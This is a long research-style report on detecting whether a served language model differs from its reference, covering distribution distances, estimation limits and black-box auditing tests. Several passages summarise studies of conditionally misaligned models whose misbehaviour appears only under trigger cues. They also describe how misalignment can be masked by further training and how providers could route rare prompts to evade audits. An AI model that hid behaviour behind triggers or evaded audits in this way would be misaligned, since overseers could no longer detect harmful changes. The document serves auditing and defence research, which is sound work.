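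Misaligned models also differ in how they misbehave. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They compiled 3,202 test items and, for each model, left out those from its training domain. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ substantially in which behaviours had changed. Earlier studies had typically used about 50 questions or fewer, sometimes fewer than ten. So few questions could easily miss a behaviour that had changed a lot.

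Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. They could predict some of this variation from the model's internal activations on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. An auditor with the reference model's weights might be able to use such predictions to choose better prompts, although the study didn't test this.

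The closest real counterpart to Srivastava's triggers comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the average rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The researchers then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the training data:

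| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, with the instruction | GPT-4.1, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

For the GPT-4o model with 20% insecure code, a tester who used the instruction would need 12 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. Without the instruction, the tester would need at least about 750.

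The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who felt bored on a road trip. When the user was on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness.

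Training a misaligned model on good examples can hide the misalignment without removing it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could pass the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

These models fall short of the worst case in two ways. Their cues are fairly common, so a tester could use one by accident. And a misalignment rate of 0% on ordinary questions only means that the answers get the same verdicts as the original model's. Their wording may still differ enough to reveal the change. Because fine-tuning affects a model's behavior so widely, it is easier to discover that a model has changed than to discover what harm the change could do.

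A provider could also keep fine-tuning from affecting ordinary prompts. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers might serve different variants of a model depending on the query. If a provider sent only a few rare prompts to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the reference model, the outputs on ordinary prompts would match the reference model's exactly, as Srivastava assumes.

### Testers who search for the difference

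Testers rarely draw all their prompts at random. If they suspect that a model has learned from insecure code, for example, they can ask it about code. A good guess cuts the number of queries needed by the same factor that it raises the frequency of triggers. If it raises the frequency from 1 in 10,000 prompts to 1 in 100, a 95% chance of finding one takes 300 queries instead of 30,000.

Testers can also look for prompts on which a tiny change to the model has a large effect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the response. At a very low temperature, the model samples randomly from the tied tokens, and a small change to its weights can break the tie.

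Suppose two tokens have equal raw scores, and fine-tuning raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 0.5 to only 0.5025. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 0.5 to 0.99995, so the total variation distance is 200 times as large. If one token had already been well ahead, lowering the temperature would have hidden the change instead.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent many short prompts three times each and kept those that got more than one answer. This required no access to the model's internals. With five such prompts and three new samples of each, the test could usually detect even a single step of fine-tuning. It scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

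This test is a strong answer to the objection that black-box testers can't find small changes. But it relies on fine-tuning shifting the model's scores almost everywhere, so it wouldn't detect a model that matches its reference exactly on ordinary prompts. The test also compares an endpoint with its own earlier outputs. Endpoints that serve the same model through different providers share border inputs more often than chance would predict, but far from always. An auditor who compared an endpoint with a local copy instead could mistake a difference in hardware or software for fine-tuning.

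Another kind of search starts with mild versions of a harmful behaviour and works towards severe ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, score the severity of each response and focus later tests on prompts that produce more severe responses, while tracking how rare those prompts are. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, four levels are enough to reach behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method induced severe overuse of computing resources and estimated its probability. The researchers tested the method on 10 open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

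The method estimates the probability over an artificial distribution of prompts, which it builds using a second language model, so the estimate may differ from the rate that users would experience. The search also needs intermediate responses that show it is getting closer. If a secret passphrase triggers the difference, there may be no such responses, because a model can respond to a nearly correct phrase exactly as it would to any other text.

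## Can the distance be computed or estimated for a language model?

The distance can be estimated if the tester can look up the probability that each model gives to a response. About ten thousand sampled responses are enough to estimate the average bisimilarity distance over a set of prompts. But the same samples give an equally accurate estimate of the total variation distance, which is the tighter bound on what tests can reveal. Estimation is much harder for a tester who sees only outputs, and over unlimited runs even a rough estimate is impossible.

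### Outputs alone

Daca and colleagues prove the impossibility with two chains that behave like coins. One outputs a and b with probability 0.5 each at every step, and the other outputs b with probability 0.5 + τ. The total variation distance over infinite runs is 0 if τ is 0, but 1 if τ is even slightly above 0, because the share of b's settles at a different value in each chain, and anyone who watches long enough can tell which chain it is.

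Suppose a procedure reads tosses of an unknown coin, always stops eventually, and reports whether the coin's distance from a fair coin is 0 or 1. On a fair coin, it must usually report 0, and it nearly always stops within some number of tosses, say a million. A coin with τ = 0.00001 produces about 10 extra b's in a million tosses, while the count typically varies by about 500. The separation is below 0.01, so the procedure reports 0 almost as often for this coin, although the right answer is 1. A procedure that takes more tosses fails in the same way on a coin with a smaller τ. The theorem rules out every confidence interval narrower than the full range from 0 to 1, at any confidence level above 50%. It holds even if the tester knows a lower bound on the chain's smallest non-zero transition probability.

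Each response from a language model ends, but a test battery with no size limit can include any number of responses. Fresh responses to the same prompt are independent draws, like coin tosses, so no finite amount of testing can establish that two models are exactly the same.

Some narrower distances can be estimated. Daca and colleagues show how to do this for the largest difference between two systems in the probability of any single starting sequence. For sequences of a fixed length, the tester counts how often each one appears in both systems and puts confidence intervals around all the differences at once. Sequences beyond a certain length add little, because a long sequence has a tiny probability unless the chain has reached a part where nothing random happens. Even for two-state chains with no transition probability below 0.1, their formula puts that length at about 184,000 steps for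 an error of 0.01. The result is also of little use for language models, because almost any particular long response is very unlikely under both models.

At a fixed horizon, the number of possible responses is finite, so a tester could in principle estimate the total variation distance by counting how often each response occurs. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) cites a lower bound for this: with $N$ possible outcomes, the worst case takes at least on the order of $N/\log N$ samples. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token responses, so the worst case would take at least on the order of 100 million samples. Real responses are concentrated on far fewer texts than are possible, but they are also much longer than two tokens.

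The bisimilarity distance is no easier. After recasting such distances as optimal transport problems, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues developed the first method with guarantees for estimating the discounted version from sampled transitions (*Distances for Markov chains from sample streams*, 2025). The method assumes that the observer sees the states, as a reader of all the tokens does. For two chains with $X$ and $Y$ states and an error of ε, the number of transitions needed grows in proportion to $XY(X+Y)/\varepsilon^2$. Two chains with 1,000 states each and an error of 0.01 would take about 20 trillion transitions, before allowing for discounting and constant factors. Calo and colleagues believe that no method can do much better for finite chains in general. They leave very large and infinite state spaces as an open problem, which they expect to need extra assumptions about the chain's structure.

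### Small errors and sudden jumps

A tester might instead estimate the transition probabilities and calculate the distance from them, but tiny errors in the estimates can change the result greatly. Fatmi and colleagues give an example in which two states are 0.05 apart, but any change to certain transition probabilities, however small, raises their distance to 1.

A simple chain behaves this way. Suppose one system always shows a. Another starts with a, then moves with probability 0.05 to a state that shows b, and otherwise to a state where it shows a forever. The distance between them is 0.05. If the second system instead has a probability ε of leaving that last state for b at each step, it will eventually show b, so the distance is 1 for every positive ε. No finite record of runs can rule out a small enough ε.

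Fatmi and colleagues prove exactly when such jumps can happen. If some choice of couplings lets the two systems, run together, reach the very same state with probability $1-\delta(s,t)$, the distance is continuous, meaning that small enough errors in the probabilities change it only slightly. Otherwise it can jump. Once the systems are in the same state, they can move together from then on, even if that state's probabilities are slightly wrong. If they are in different states that merely behave alike, an error might affect only one of those states, so the two may stop behaving alike.

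If we compare two language models as disconnected halves of one chain, the joint run never reaches a common state, so by this criterion any distance below 1 can change discontinuously. We can fix this by giving both models the same end state. If all responses eventually end, every joint run then either shows a mismatch or reaches that state, so the distance is continuous.

Fatmi and colleagues also give a polynomial-time test for continuity. The test starts with a list of the pairs of states that are bisimilar but can't be brought to a common state with certainty. It then adds any pair for which every optimal coupling leads, with some probability, to a pair already on the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The distance is continuous for all remaining pairs. In their experiments, the test usually took no longer than calculating the distance. Discontinuities were common in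 some benchmarks. In a 143-state model of a communication protocol, for example, the distance was continuous for only 23% of pairs. Calculating the distances for that model took 156 seconds and checking continuity took 253, which suggests that these programs are far from being able to handle a language model.

A fixed horizon removes the jumps. Suppose our estimate of one model's next-token distribution is off by at most $\eta$ in total variation distance after every text. By the triangle inequality, the distance over $n$ tokens is off by at most $n\eta$. Discounting also removes them, because late differences count for little. With a discount factor $c$, the error is at most $\eta c/(1-c)$, or $99\eta$ for $c=0.99$.

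But a continuous distance can be very hard to estimate this way. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over 500 tokens, η would have to be 0.00002. Estimating a fair coin's probability of heads that precisely takes about 600 million tosses, and the tester would need comparable precision for every text the model might write.

### Exact distances for known chains

No algorithm can always decide whether the total variation distance between two Markov chains exceeds a given number, even when every transition probability is known. Kiefer proved this using probabilistic automata, which are machines that read a word and accept it with some probability. No algorithm can always tell whether such a machine accepts at least one word with probability above ½. Kiefer turns each machine into two chains that write random words and then a final label. In the second chain, the final label depends on whether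 the machine would accept the word. The probability of a certain event differs between the chains by an easily calculated amount, and the probability of some other event differs by more exactly when the machine accepts at least one word with probability above ½. An algorithm that could always decide whether the distance exceeds that amount would therefore solve the unsolvable problem about the machine. It remains open whether an algorithm could decide if the distance is at least a given number, rather than strictly above it.

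We can approximate the total variation distance as closely as we like, but Kiefer shows that doing so is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a broad class of puzzles. This holds even for chains that never return to a state. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) finds a similar obstacle in the simpler setting where each symbol is independent of the others, because two exact distances would be enough to count the sequences with a given probability. In that setting, computing the bisimilarity distance takes one multiplication per symbol.

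However, these proofs rely on very small differences in distance. In Kiefer's construction, the distance encodes how many words of a certain length an ordinary automaton rejects. With two letters, ten states and words of length 20, one more rejected word changes the distance by about $10^{-26}$. The hardness comes from computing the distance that precisely, and an auditor would need only two decimal places.

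For ordinary chains, the bisimilarity distance is a good substitute for the total variation distance because it can be computed in polynomial time. This advantage disappears for a language model because the model has a state for every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Working backwards through all of them would give the bisimilarity distance, but anyone who could do that could also compute the total variation distance exactly by adding up the differences in the texts' probabilities.

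### Sampling with token probabilities

Instead of going through every text, we can sample. As before, let $p$ be the reference model's probabilities and $q$ the fine-tuned model's. Both distances were given earlier as sums over all token sequences. Dividing each term by the reference model's probability of the sequence turns the sums into averages over responses that the reference model writes:

$$1-\delta_n=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\left[\prod_{i=1}^n\min\left\{1,\frac{q(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}\right\}\right],$$

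$$1-\mathrm{TV}_n=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\left[\min\left\{1,\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{q(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}\right\}\right].$$

To estimate both distances, we sample responses from the reference model and divide each token's probability under the other model by its probability under the reference model. We then give each response two scores. For the bisimilarity distance, we cap each token's ratio at 1 and then multiply the ratios. For the total variation distance, we multiply the ratios first and then cap the product at 1. The estimate of each distance is 1 minus the average of its scores.

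For example, the reference model writes "yes" with probability 0.5 at every step, and the other model writes it with probability 0.6. If responses are two tokens long, the reference model writes each of the four possible responses equally often.

| Response | Score with a cap on every token | Score with one cap on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| yes yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes no | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| no yes | 0.80 | 0.96 |
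| no no | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.89 |

This gives the distances found earlier, 0.19 and 0.11. Capping every token can only lower a response's score, so on any sample the estimated bisimilarity distance is at least as large as the estimated total variation distance.

All the scores lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 10,000 of them is within 0.014 of its true value with 95% confidence, no matter how long the responses are or how many tokens the vocabulary contains. Canonne and Rubinfeld proved the corresponding result for total variation distance in general. Given samples and the ability to look up probabilities, an error of ε takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, whatever the number of possible outcomes, and no method can do fundamentally better. (One of their examples was an early kind of language model, Google's published statistics on five-word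 sequences.)

When the models are close, the estimates are more precise than this. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.999 have a standard deviation of at most 0.032, so the typical error in an average estimated from 10,000 scores is about 0.0003.

The guarantee applies only to the prompts in the sample, or to the average over the distribution they were drawn from. If the models differ on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no prompt on which they differ, and both estimates are then exactly 0.

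The method also works for a whole battery, because the probabilities of independent responses multiply. We simulate the battery on the reference model, multiply the ratios for all the responses, cap the result at 1, and average over many simulated batteries. This estimates the separation available to a tester who keeps every response in full. For 250 tosses of the slightly biased coin, it would give about 0.13, compared with the earlier cap of 0.92. The method needs a lot of sampling, since 10,000 simulations of a 250-run battery take 2.5 million responses.

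### Who has this kind of access?

A developer who fine-tunes its own model has both sets of weights and can calculate everything. An outside auditor who has only the reference model's weights can sample from the API instead of the reference model and swap $p$ and $q$ in the formulas, because the sum of the smaller probabilities is the same whichever model comes first. The API then only has to return the probability of each token it chose, and the auditor can calculate the reference model's probabilities locally. But the auditor has to trust the probabilities that the API returns, which the provider could falsify.

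Decoding settings count as part of a model, so the probabilities must also be the ones it samples from after applying temperature and any rule that cuts off unlikely tokens.

Rounding errors inflate the estimated bisimilarity distance much more than the estimated total variation distance. Suppose the models are identical, but hardware differences randomly shift the logarithm of each token's ratio up or down by 0.001. Over 500 tokens, the shifts mostly cancel, and the estimated total variation distance is about 0.009. If we cap each token's ratio, the upward shifts no longer make up for the downward ones, and the estimated bisimilarity distance is about 0.22, which an auditor could easily mistake for the effect of fine-tuning.

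### Speculative decoding computes the same quantity

The score with a cap on every token is the probability that speculative decoding accepts the whole response. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the acceptance rule described earlier and proved its link to total variation distance. After a rejection, the algorithm draws a replacement token from the part of the large target model's distribution that exceeds the small draft model's. This keeps the distribution of the final text the same as the target model's.

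*Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) uses the same rule and notes that the output matches the target's distribution only up to hardware precision. *TVP* (November 2026) calls the link between acceptance and total variation distance a standard result and uses it to justify training draft models directly for a small total variation distance.

Anyone with both models could therefore estimate the bisimilarity distance by using the reference model as the draft and the fine-tuned model as the target. The share of responses that the algorithm accepts in full is an estimate of $1-\delta_n$. Averaging the acceptance probabilities gives a better estimate than counting acceptances because it removes the noise from the algorithm's random choices.

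Leviathan and colleagues found that an 11-billion-parameter translation model accepted about 20% of tokens from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone. The average distance for a single token was therefore about 0.8. If each token had the same independent chance of acceptance, as their analysis assumes for simplicity, the distance over five tokens would be above 0.999.

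### What the bisimilarity distance still offers

If token probabilities are available from both models, there is little reason to use the bisimilarity distance instead of the total variation distance as a bound on black-box tests. Estimating it takes the same samples, but it gives a looser bound and is more sensitive to rounding.

The distance is more useful when someone can guarantee a limit on the difference at every step. Suppose a provider's sampling rule kept every next-token distribution within 0.00001 of the reference model's, whatever the preceding text. The bisimilarity distance over 1,000 tokens would then be at most 0.01 on every prompt, including secret passphrases that no sample would contain. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee such a limit, so the provider would have to build it into the sampling rule.

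The capped ratios of individual tokens also show where two models differ. If a response gets a low score, a developer can use them to check whether the cause is one decisive word in a refusal, with a ratio well below 1, or small differences spread over a whole paragraph. The capped ratio for the whole response doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The exact algorithms can also compute the distance for small systems with hidden states, such as a random controller with a hundred internal states that chooses a customer-service assistant's canned replies. The bisimilarity distance between two versions of the controller would limit how well any test of their replies could tell them apart.

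### Learned substitutes

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, have tried to learn approximate bisimulation distances with neural networks. Calo and colleagues object that these approximations lack the guarantees of the original distances. One such approximation, MICo, is nevertheless the basis for a distance between runs of AI agents.

MICo, short for "matching under independent coupling", comes from a 2021 paper by Castro and co-authors. It avoids the search for the best coupling by letting the two systems move independently. A network turns each state into a list of numbers, and a formula calculates the distance between any two states from their lists. Training adjusts the network until each distance matches the immediate difference plus the discounted distance between a pair of sampled next states, so it requires only samples and not the transition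 probabilities.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, adapted MICo to agents that hold conversations and use tools. They wanted to measure how consistently one agent behaves when it starts twice from the same conversation. A language model compares the actions of the two runs at each turn and scores them 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The recursive semantic divergence at state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of these scores,

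$$U(s,s)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,d(a_t,a'_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the actions of two independent runs at turn $t$, $d$ is the score, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. After training on pairs of recorded runs, the network estimates this sum from the current conversation without running the agent again. If the true value is 0.1 and the scores are reliable, at least 80% of the agent's next actions are equivalent to one another.

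Abichandani and colleagues then used the estimate as a training signal, rewarding small Qwen models for low divergence. They measured consistency by how much an agent's progress varied over eight runs of the same task, relative to the average progress. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, this variation fell by 50.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 26.8% for one with 7 billion. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, it fell by 30.9% for the smaller model but rose by 14.2% for the larger one. Across these two models and two newer Qwen models, variation fell in seven of eight comparisons, and final progress improved in all eight.

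Abichandani and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare the actions of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models directly. Divergence fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but didn't improve on τ²-bench (0.873 to 0.875). With only eight test tasks per benchmark, one task can change the result considerably. The increase in variation on τ²-bench came partly from a task that the trained agent failed more often. They acknowledge that an agent that always fails in the same way would get a perfect consistency score.

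Recursive semantic divergence can't replace the bisimilarity distance in an audit, because its independent coupling gives identical random models a positive distance. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each. Two independent copies of it disagree half the time, so their divergence is 0.5. A fine-tuned model that always answers "yes" also disagrees with the reference model half the time, so its divergence from the reference model is the same. The bisimilarity distance is 0 between the two copies and 0.5 between the fine-tuned model and the reference model.

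Independent runs are still a valid coupling, so the probability that they ever differ is an upper bound on the total variation distance. This bound is useless for ordinary prose because two independent samples almost never match word for word unless they are very short.

For a single token, a simple correction is to subtract the average of the two models' distances from themselves. In the example, the corrected distance is 0 for the two copies and 0.25 for the model that always says "yes". In general, it is half the sum of the squared differences in probability, which is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. It is never larger than the total variation distance, so it can show that two models differ but can't put an upper limit on how much.

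## What have black-box comparisons of real models detected?

Black-box tests usually detect the replacement of one model by another, and a few hundred short responses are often enough to detect light fine-tuning. The tests are much worse at detecting mild compression of a model's weights, and some flag a change when an honest provider has only changed its hardware or added a system prompt. Each successful detection also implies a minimum distance between the two models, though often a small one.

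### Two tests of equality

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, tests whether an API and a reference model have exactly the same output distribution. The tester collects equally many responses from each and, for every pair of responses to the same prompt, counts the positions where both have the same token. If the models are identical, responses from different models should agree as often as responses from the same one. The test looks for a shortfall. If $p_i(x)$ and $q_i(x)$ are the probabilities that the two models' $i$-th token is $x$, the expected shortfall for one prompt is proportional to

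$$\sum_i\sum_x\bigl(p_i(x)-q_i(x)\bigr)^2.$$

This sum depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model writes two words, each "yes" or "no" at random, and another picks the first word at random and then repeats it. The sum is 0, although the total variation distance between the models is 0.5. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because more thorough comparisons need more data. For example, a test that looks for exact duplicates may find none in a small sample.

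Their main experiment used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages as prompts, with responses of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They altered five Llama and Mistral models by adding a watermark or storing the weights at one of three lower precisions. With a 5% false-positive rate and 250 responses each from the original and altered models, about 10 per prompt, the median power (the probability of an alarm when the models differ) was 77.4%. Power was much lower for 16-bit weights, the mildest change.

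Many APIs return text instead of tokens, which makes the test weaker. When Gao and colleagues compared characters, the test's power for Llama 3.1 8B was still 100% against 4-bit weights, but it was only 32% against the watermark and 7% against 8-bit weights, the latter barely above the false-positive rate. The test detected every swap between model families and about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

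Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. This held even for the model trained on code, although all the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues needs only one API response per prompt. The tester draws 100 responses to the same prompt from a local copy of the reference model, then ranks all 101 by how unexpected their tokens are, measured as the average logarithm of each token's rank among the reference model's candidates for that position. If the API serves the reference model, its response is equally likely to land anywhere in this ranking. Its percentiles over many prompts should therefore spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the test reports a difference when they don't.

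Zhu and colleagues simulated 500 audits for each comparison, with 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, responses of up to 30 tokens and a 5% false-positive rate. They also considered providers who send only some requests to the altered model. If a provider picks a share $q$ of requests at random, the distance per response is exactly $q$ times what it would be under full replacement. The table gives power averaged over all shares from 0 to 1, so a test that couldn't detect the change at all would have an average power of about 0.05. For a fair comparison, they also gave Model Equality Testing 100 API responses, 10 for each of 10 prompts.

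| Change to the model | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreaking prompt, six cases | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |
| Llama 3.2 3B with 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 2 9B with 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B with 8-bit weights | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Gemma 2 9B with 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.043 |

In a separate experiment, two models were fine-tuned on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank-based test detected a change within the first pass through the data and did better than Model Equality Testing throughout.

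Zhang and colleagues used Model Equality Testing as a second check on resellers' endpoints. They warn that passing the test doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled responses.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues identify models by asking for obscure numerical facts. Most models agree on well-known facts, while a model asked about something too obscure gives a different answer each time. Some questions between these extremes get a consistent answer from a model, sometimes with an error that other models don't share. In a trial with four models, each reproduced its own recorded answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

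The KBF method collected between 105 and 681 of these questions for each reference model. The reference then answered the same questions again, to measure how often it disagreed with its earlier answers. An API fails the audit if it disagrees with the reference's answers significantly more often than a cautious upper estimate of that rate.

Among 16 commercial endpoints, KBF detected all 155 swaps in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each endpoint with itself, or in 28 further self-comparisons in September 2026, which included newer models. Zero false alarms in 28 trials is still compatible with an average false-positive rate of about 10%.

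Partial swaps were harder to detect. With two rounds of questions, the provider had to divert between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before KBF detected the swap 95% of the time.

All 155 swaps involved a different model. A lightly fine-tuned model would probably retain most of the original's facts, including the wrong ones, so KBF's success at detecting swaps is weak evidence that it would detect fine-tuning.

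### Can a judge recognise the original?

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) applies a guessing game to distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Hasan counts the student as indistinguishable from the teacher if no tester from a specified class can beat random guessing by more than ε. The definition also fixes the source of the prompts, the number of queries and the available computation. The margin over random guessing, which Hasan calls the advantage, is half the separation.

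In one experiment, the teacher was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the student had 0.5 billion. The judge, a Llama model, was given a response from each and had to pick the teacher's. Hasan tested every pair in both orders and kept only the cases where the judge picked the same response twice. Before distillation, the judge was right in 65.8% of these cases, an advantage of 0.158 over chance. After the student was trained on 4,000 of the teacher's responses, the advantage fell to 0.081.

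These figures overstate how well the judge did on the whole set, because it was consistent on only 64.4% of prompts before distillation and 53.4% after. If it guessed at random on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 60% before distillation and 54% after, so its advantage would fall from 0.10 to 0.04.

Hasan also trained small language models to classify single responses as the teacher's or the student's. One of them, DistilBERT, was right 77.8% of the time before distillation and 59.8% after, much better than the judge even though it saw less text. For a Llama teacher and its distilled student, a classifier based on RoBERTa was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, but DistilBERT was right 54.5% of the time. When one tester can't tell two models apart, a better one may therefore still be able to.

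### From detection rates to distances

We can use the theory backwards to find how far apart two models must be for a test to succeed as often as it did. A test's power minus its false-positive rate can't exceed the battery's separation. For Model Equality Testing, the separation is therefore at least 0.774 − 0.05 = 0.724. If $\bar d$ is the average total variation distance per response, the accumulation formula gives

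$$1-(1-\bar d)^{250}\ge 0.724,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar d\ge 1-0.276^{1/250}\approx 0.005.$$

Only the API's 250 responses can increase the separation, because the test's other 250 responses come from the reference model and have the same distribution whichever model the API serves.

The calculation assumes that the responses are independent and that each prompt is a new random draw from the 25. It also treats 77.4% as the true power for a single pair of models. That percentage is a median over several alterations, averaged over models and sets of prompts, so the result is a typical figure for compression and watermarking.

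The same calculation works for other results. Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 3B on two commercial APIs with a local copy running on an A6000 chip. The rank-based test rejected Novita's API in 98.8% of trials and Nebius's in 96.2%. It also rejected the same model running on an A100 chip in 9.4% of trials, so 9.4% is a safer false-positive rate to use than the nominal 5%. With that rate, the Novita and Nebius results give minimum distances from the A100 copy, assuming the trials are fair repetitions of an audit with 100 independent responses.

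| Comparison | Separation, at least | API or student responses | Average distance per response, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed or watermarked models (Gao and colleagues) | 0.724 | 250 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 8B after 42 steps of fine-tuning (Gao and colleagues) | 0.45 | 250 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B from Novita (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.894 | 100 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.2 3B from Nebius (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.868 | 100 | 0.020 |
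| Qwen student before distillation (Hasan) | 0.556 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Qwen student after distillation (Hasan) | 0.196 | 1 | 0.20 |

The row for fine-tuning assumes that this experiment also used 250 responses. The last two rows use DistilBERT's accuracy. The separation is twice that accuracy minus 1, and it is also the minimum distance because DistilBERT reads only one response.

These minimums also apply to the bisimilarity distance, which is never smaller. But the true distances could be far larger. The figure of 0.005 would be exact only if the models differed by a telltale output and the test used it perfectly. If they differed more like a fair coin and a slightly biased one, even an ideal test would need a distance of about 0.07 per response to reach the same separation. A weak tester can also greatly understate a distance. If its inconsistent answers count as random guesses, Hasan's pairwise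 judge gives a minimum of only 0.11 before distillation, compared with 0.56 from the classifier.

### Agents that look for differences

A test of equality can show that two models differ without showing how. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team built agents to find and describe the differences. Each agent is a language model that writes prompts, reads up to five responses per prompt from each model, and uses them to choose its next prompts. After at most 10 turns, it must report either a difference it has checked or no difference. The researchers ran 50 agents per comparison, each starting from a different prompt.

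The agents found many differences between real models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne. When both models were the same, the agents rarely reported a difference.

To test the agents on known differences, the team gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agents often found the behaviour but were worse at working out what triggered it. In one case, the model indented code differently whenever the prompt mentioned an animal, and an agent noticed the indentation but not the connection with animals. For subtle behaviours like this, agents that could compare the two models nearly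 always did better than agents that saw only the altered one.

The agents did worse with a real fine-tuned model, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user was a woman. They reported several differences that held up in spot checks, including shorter answers and fewer reminders that the model was an AI, but none of them found the assumption about gender. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the fine-tuned model, because its training had changed so much else. That seems fair as a judgement of the agents, but real-world fine-tuning also has side effects, so an auditor might correctly conclude that a model has changed and still miss the change that matters most.

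We can't calculate minimum distances from these results, because the agents' scores combine partial credit for finding a behaviour with partial credit for finding its trigger. We would need a yes-or-no verdict from each agent, along with error rates for both identical and altered models.

### The noise floor

Even identical weights don't always produce the same output distribution. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other users' requests the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the most likely token was always chosen.

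Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, measured the effect for a small Qwen model by running identical weights on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. For 500-token stories about a robot learning to paint, the total variation distance between the two programs' output distributions was 0.586. Someone who knew both distributions exactly could tell which program had written a story 79% of the time. About half of the distance came from stories containing a token that one program allowed but the other excluded because it was not among its 20 most likely candidates.

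When Price and colleagues recalculated the probabilities of the same stories with different numbers of requests processed together, their estimate fell to 0.363 in one case and 0.423 in another. They also averaged repeated measurements to reduce how much noise inflated the estimate. After averaging, the estimated distance between two settings that used the same underlying code was no larger than that between one setting and a copy of itself, while the estimate for two settings that really differed stayed above zero.

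A powerful enough test of exact equality will therefore reject honest providers. Zhu and colleagues found only mild signs of this with short responses. When they moved three models from one chip to another, the rank-based test rejected them in 6% to 9% of trials and Model Equality Testing in 8% to 14%. Both tests use far less information than Price and colleagues had, and differences have less room to accumulate over 30 tokens than over 500.

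Harmless differences in formatting can have a much larger effect. Model Equality Testing rejected one provider's version of Mistral in every trial because that version left out the space at the start of each response. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

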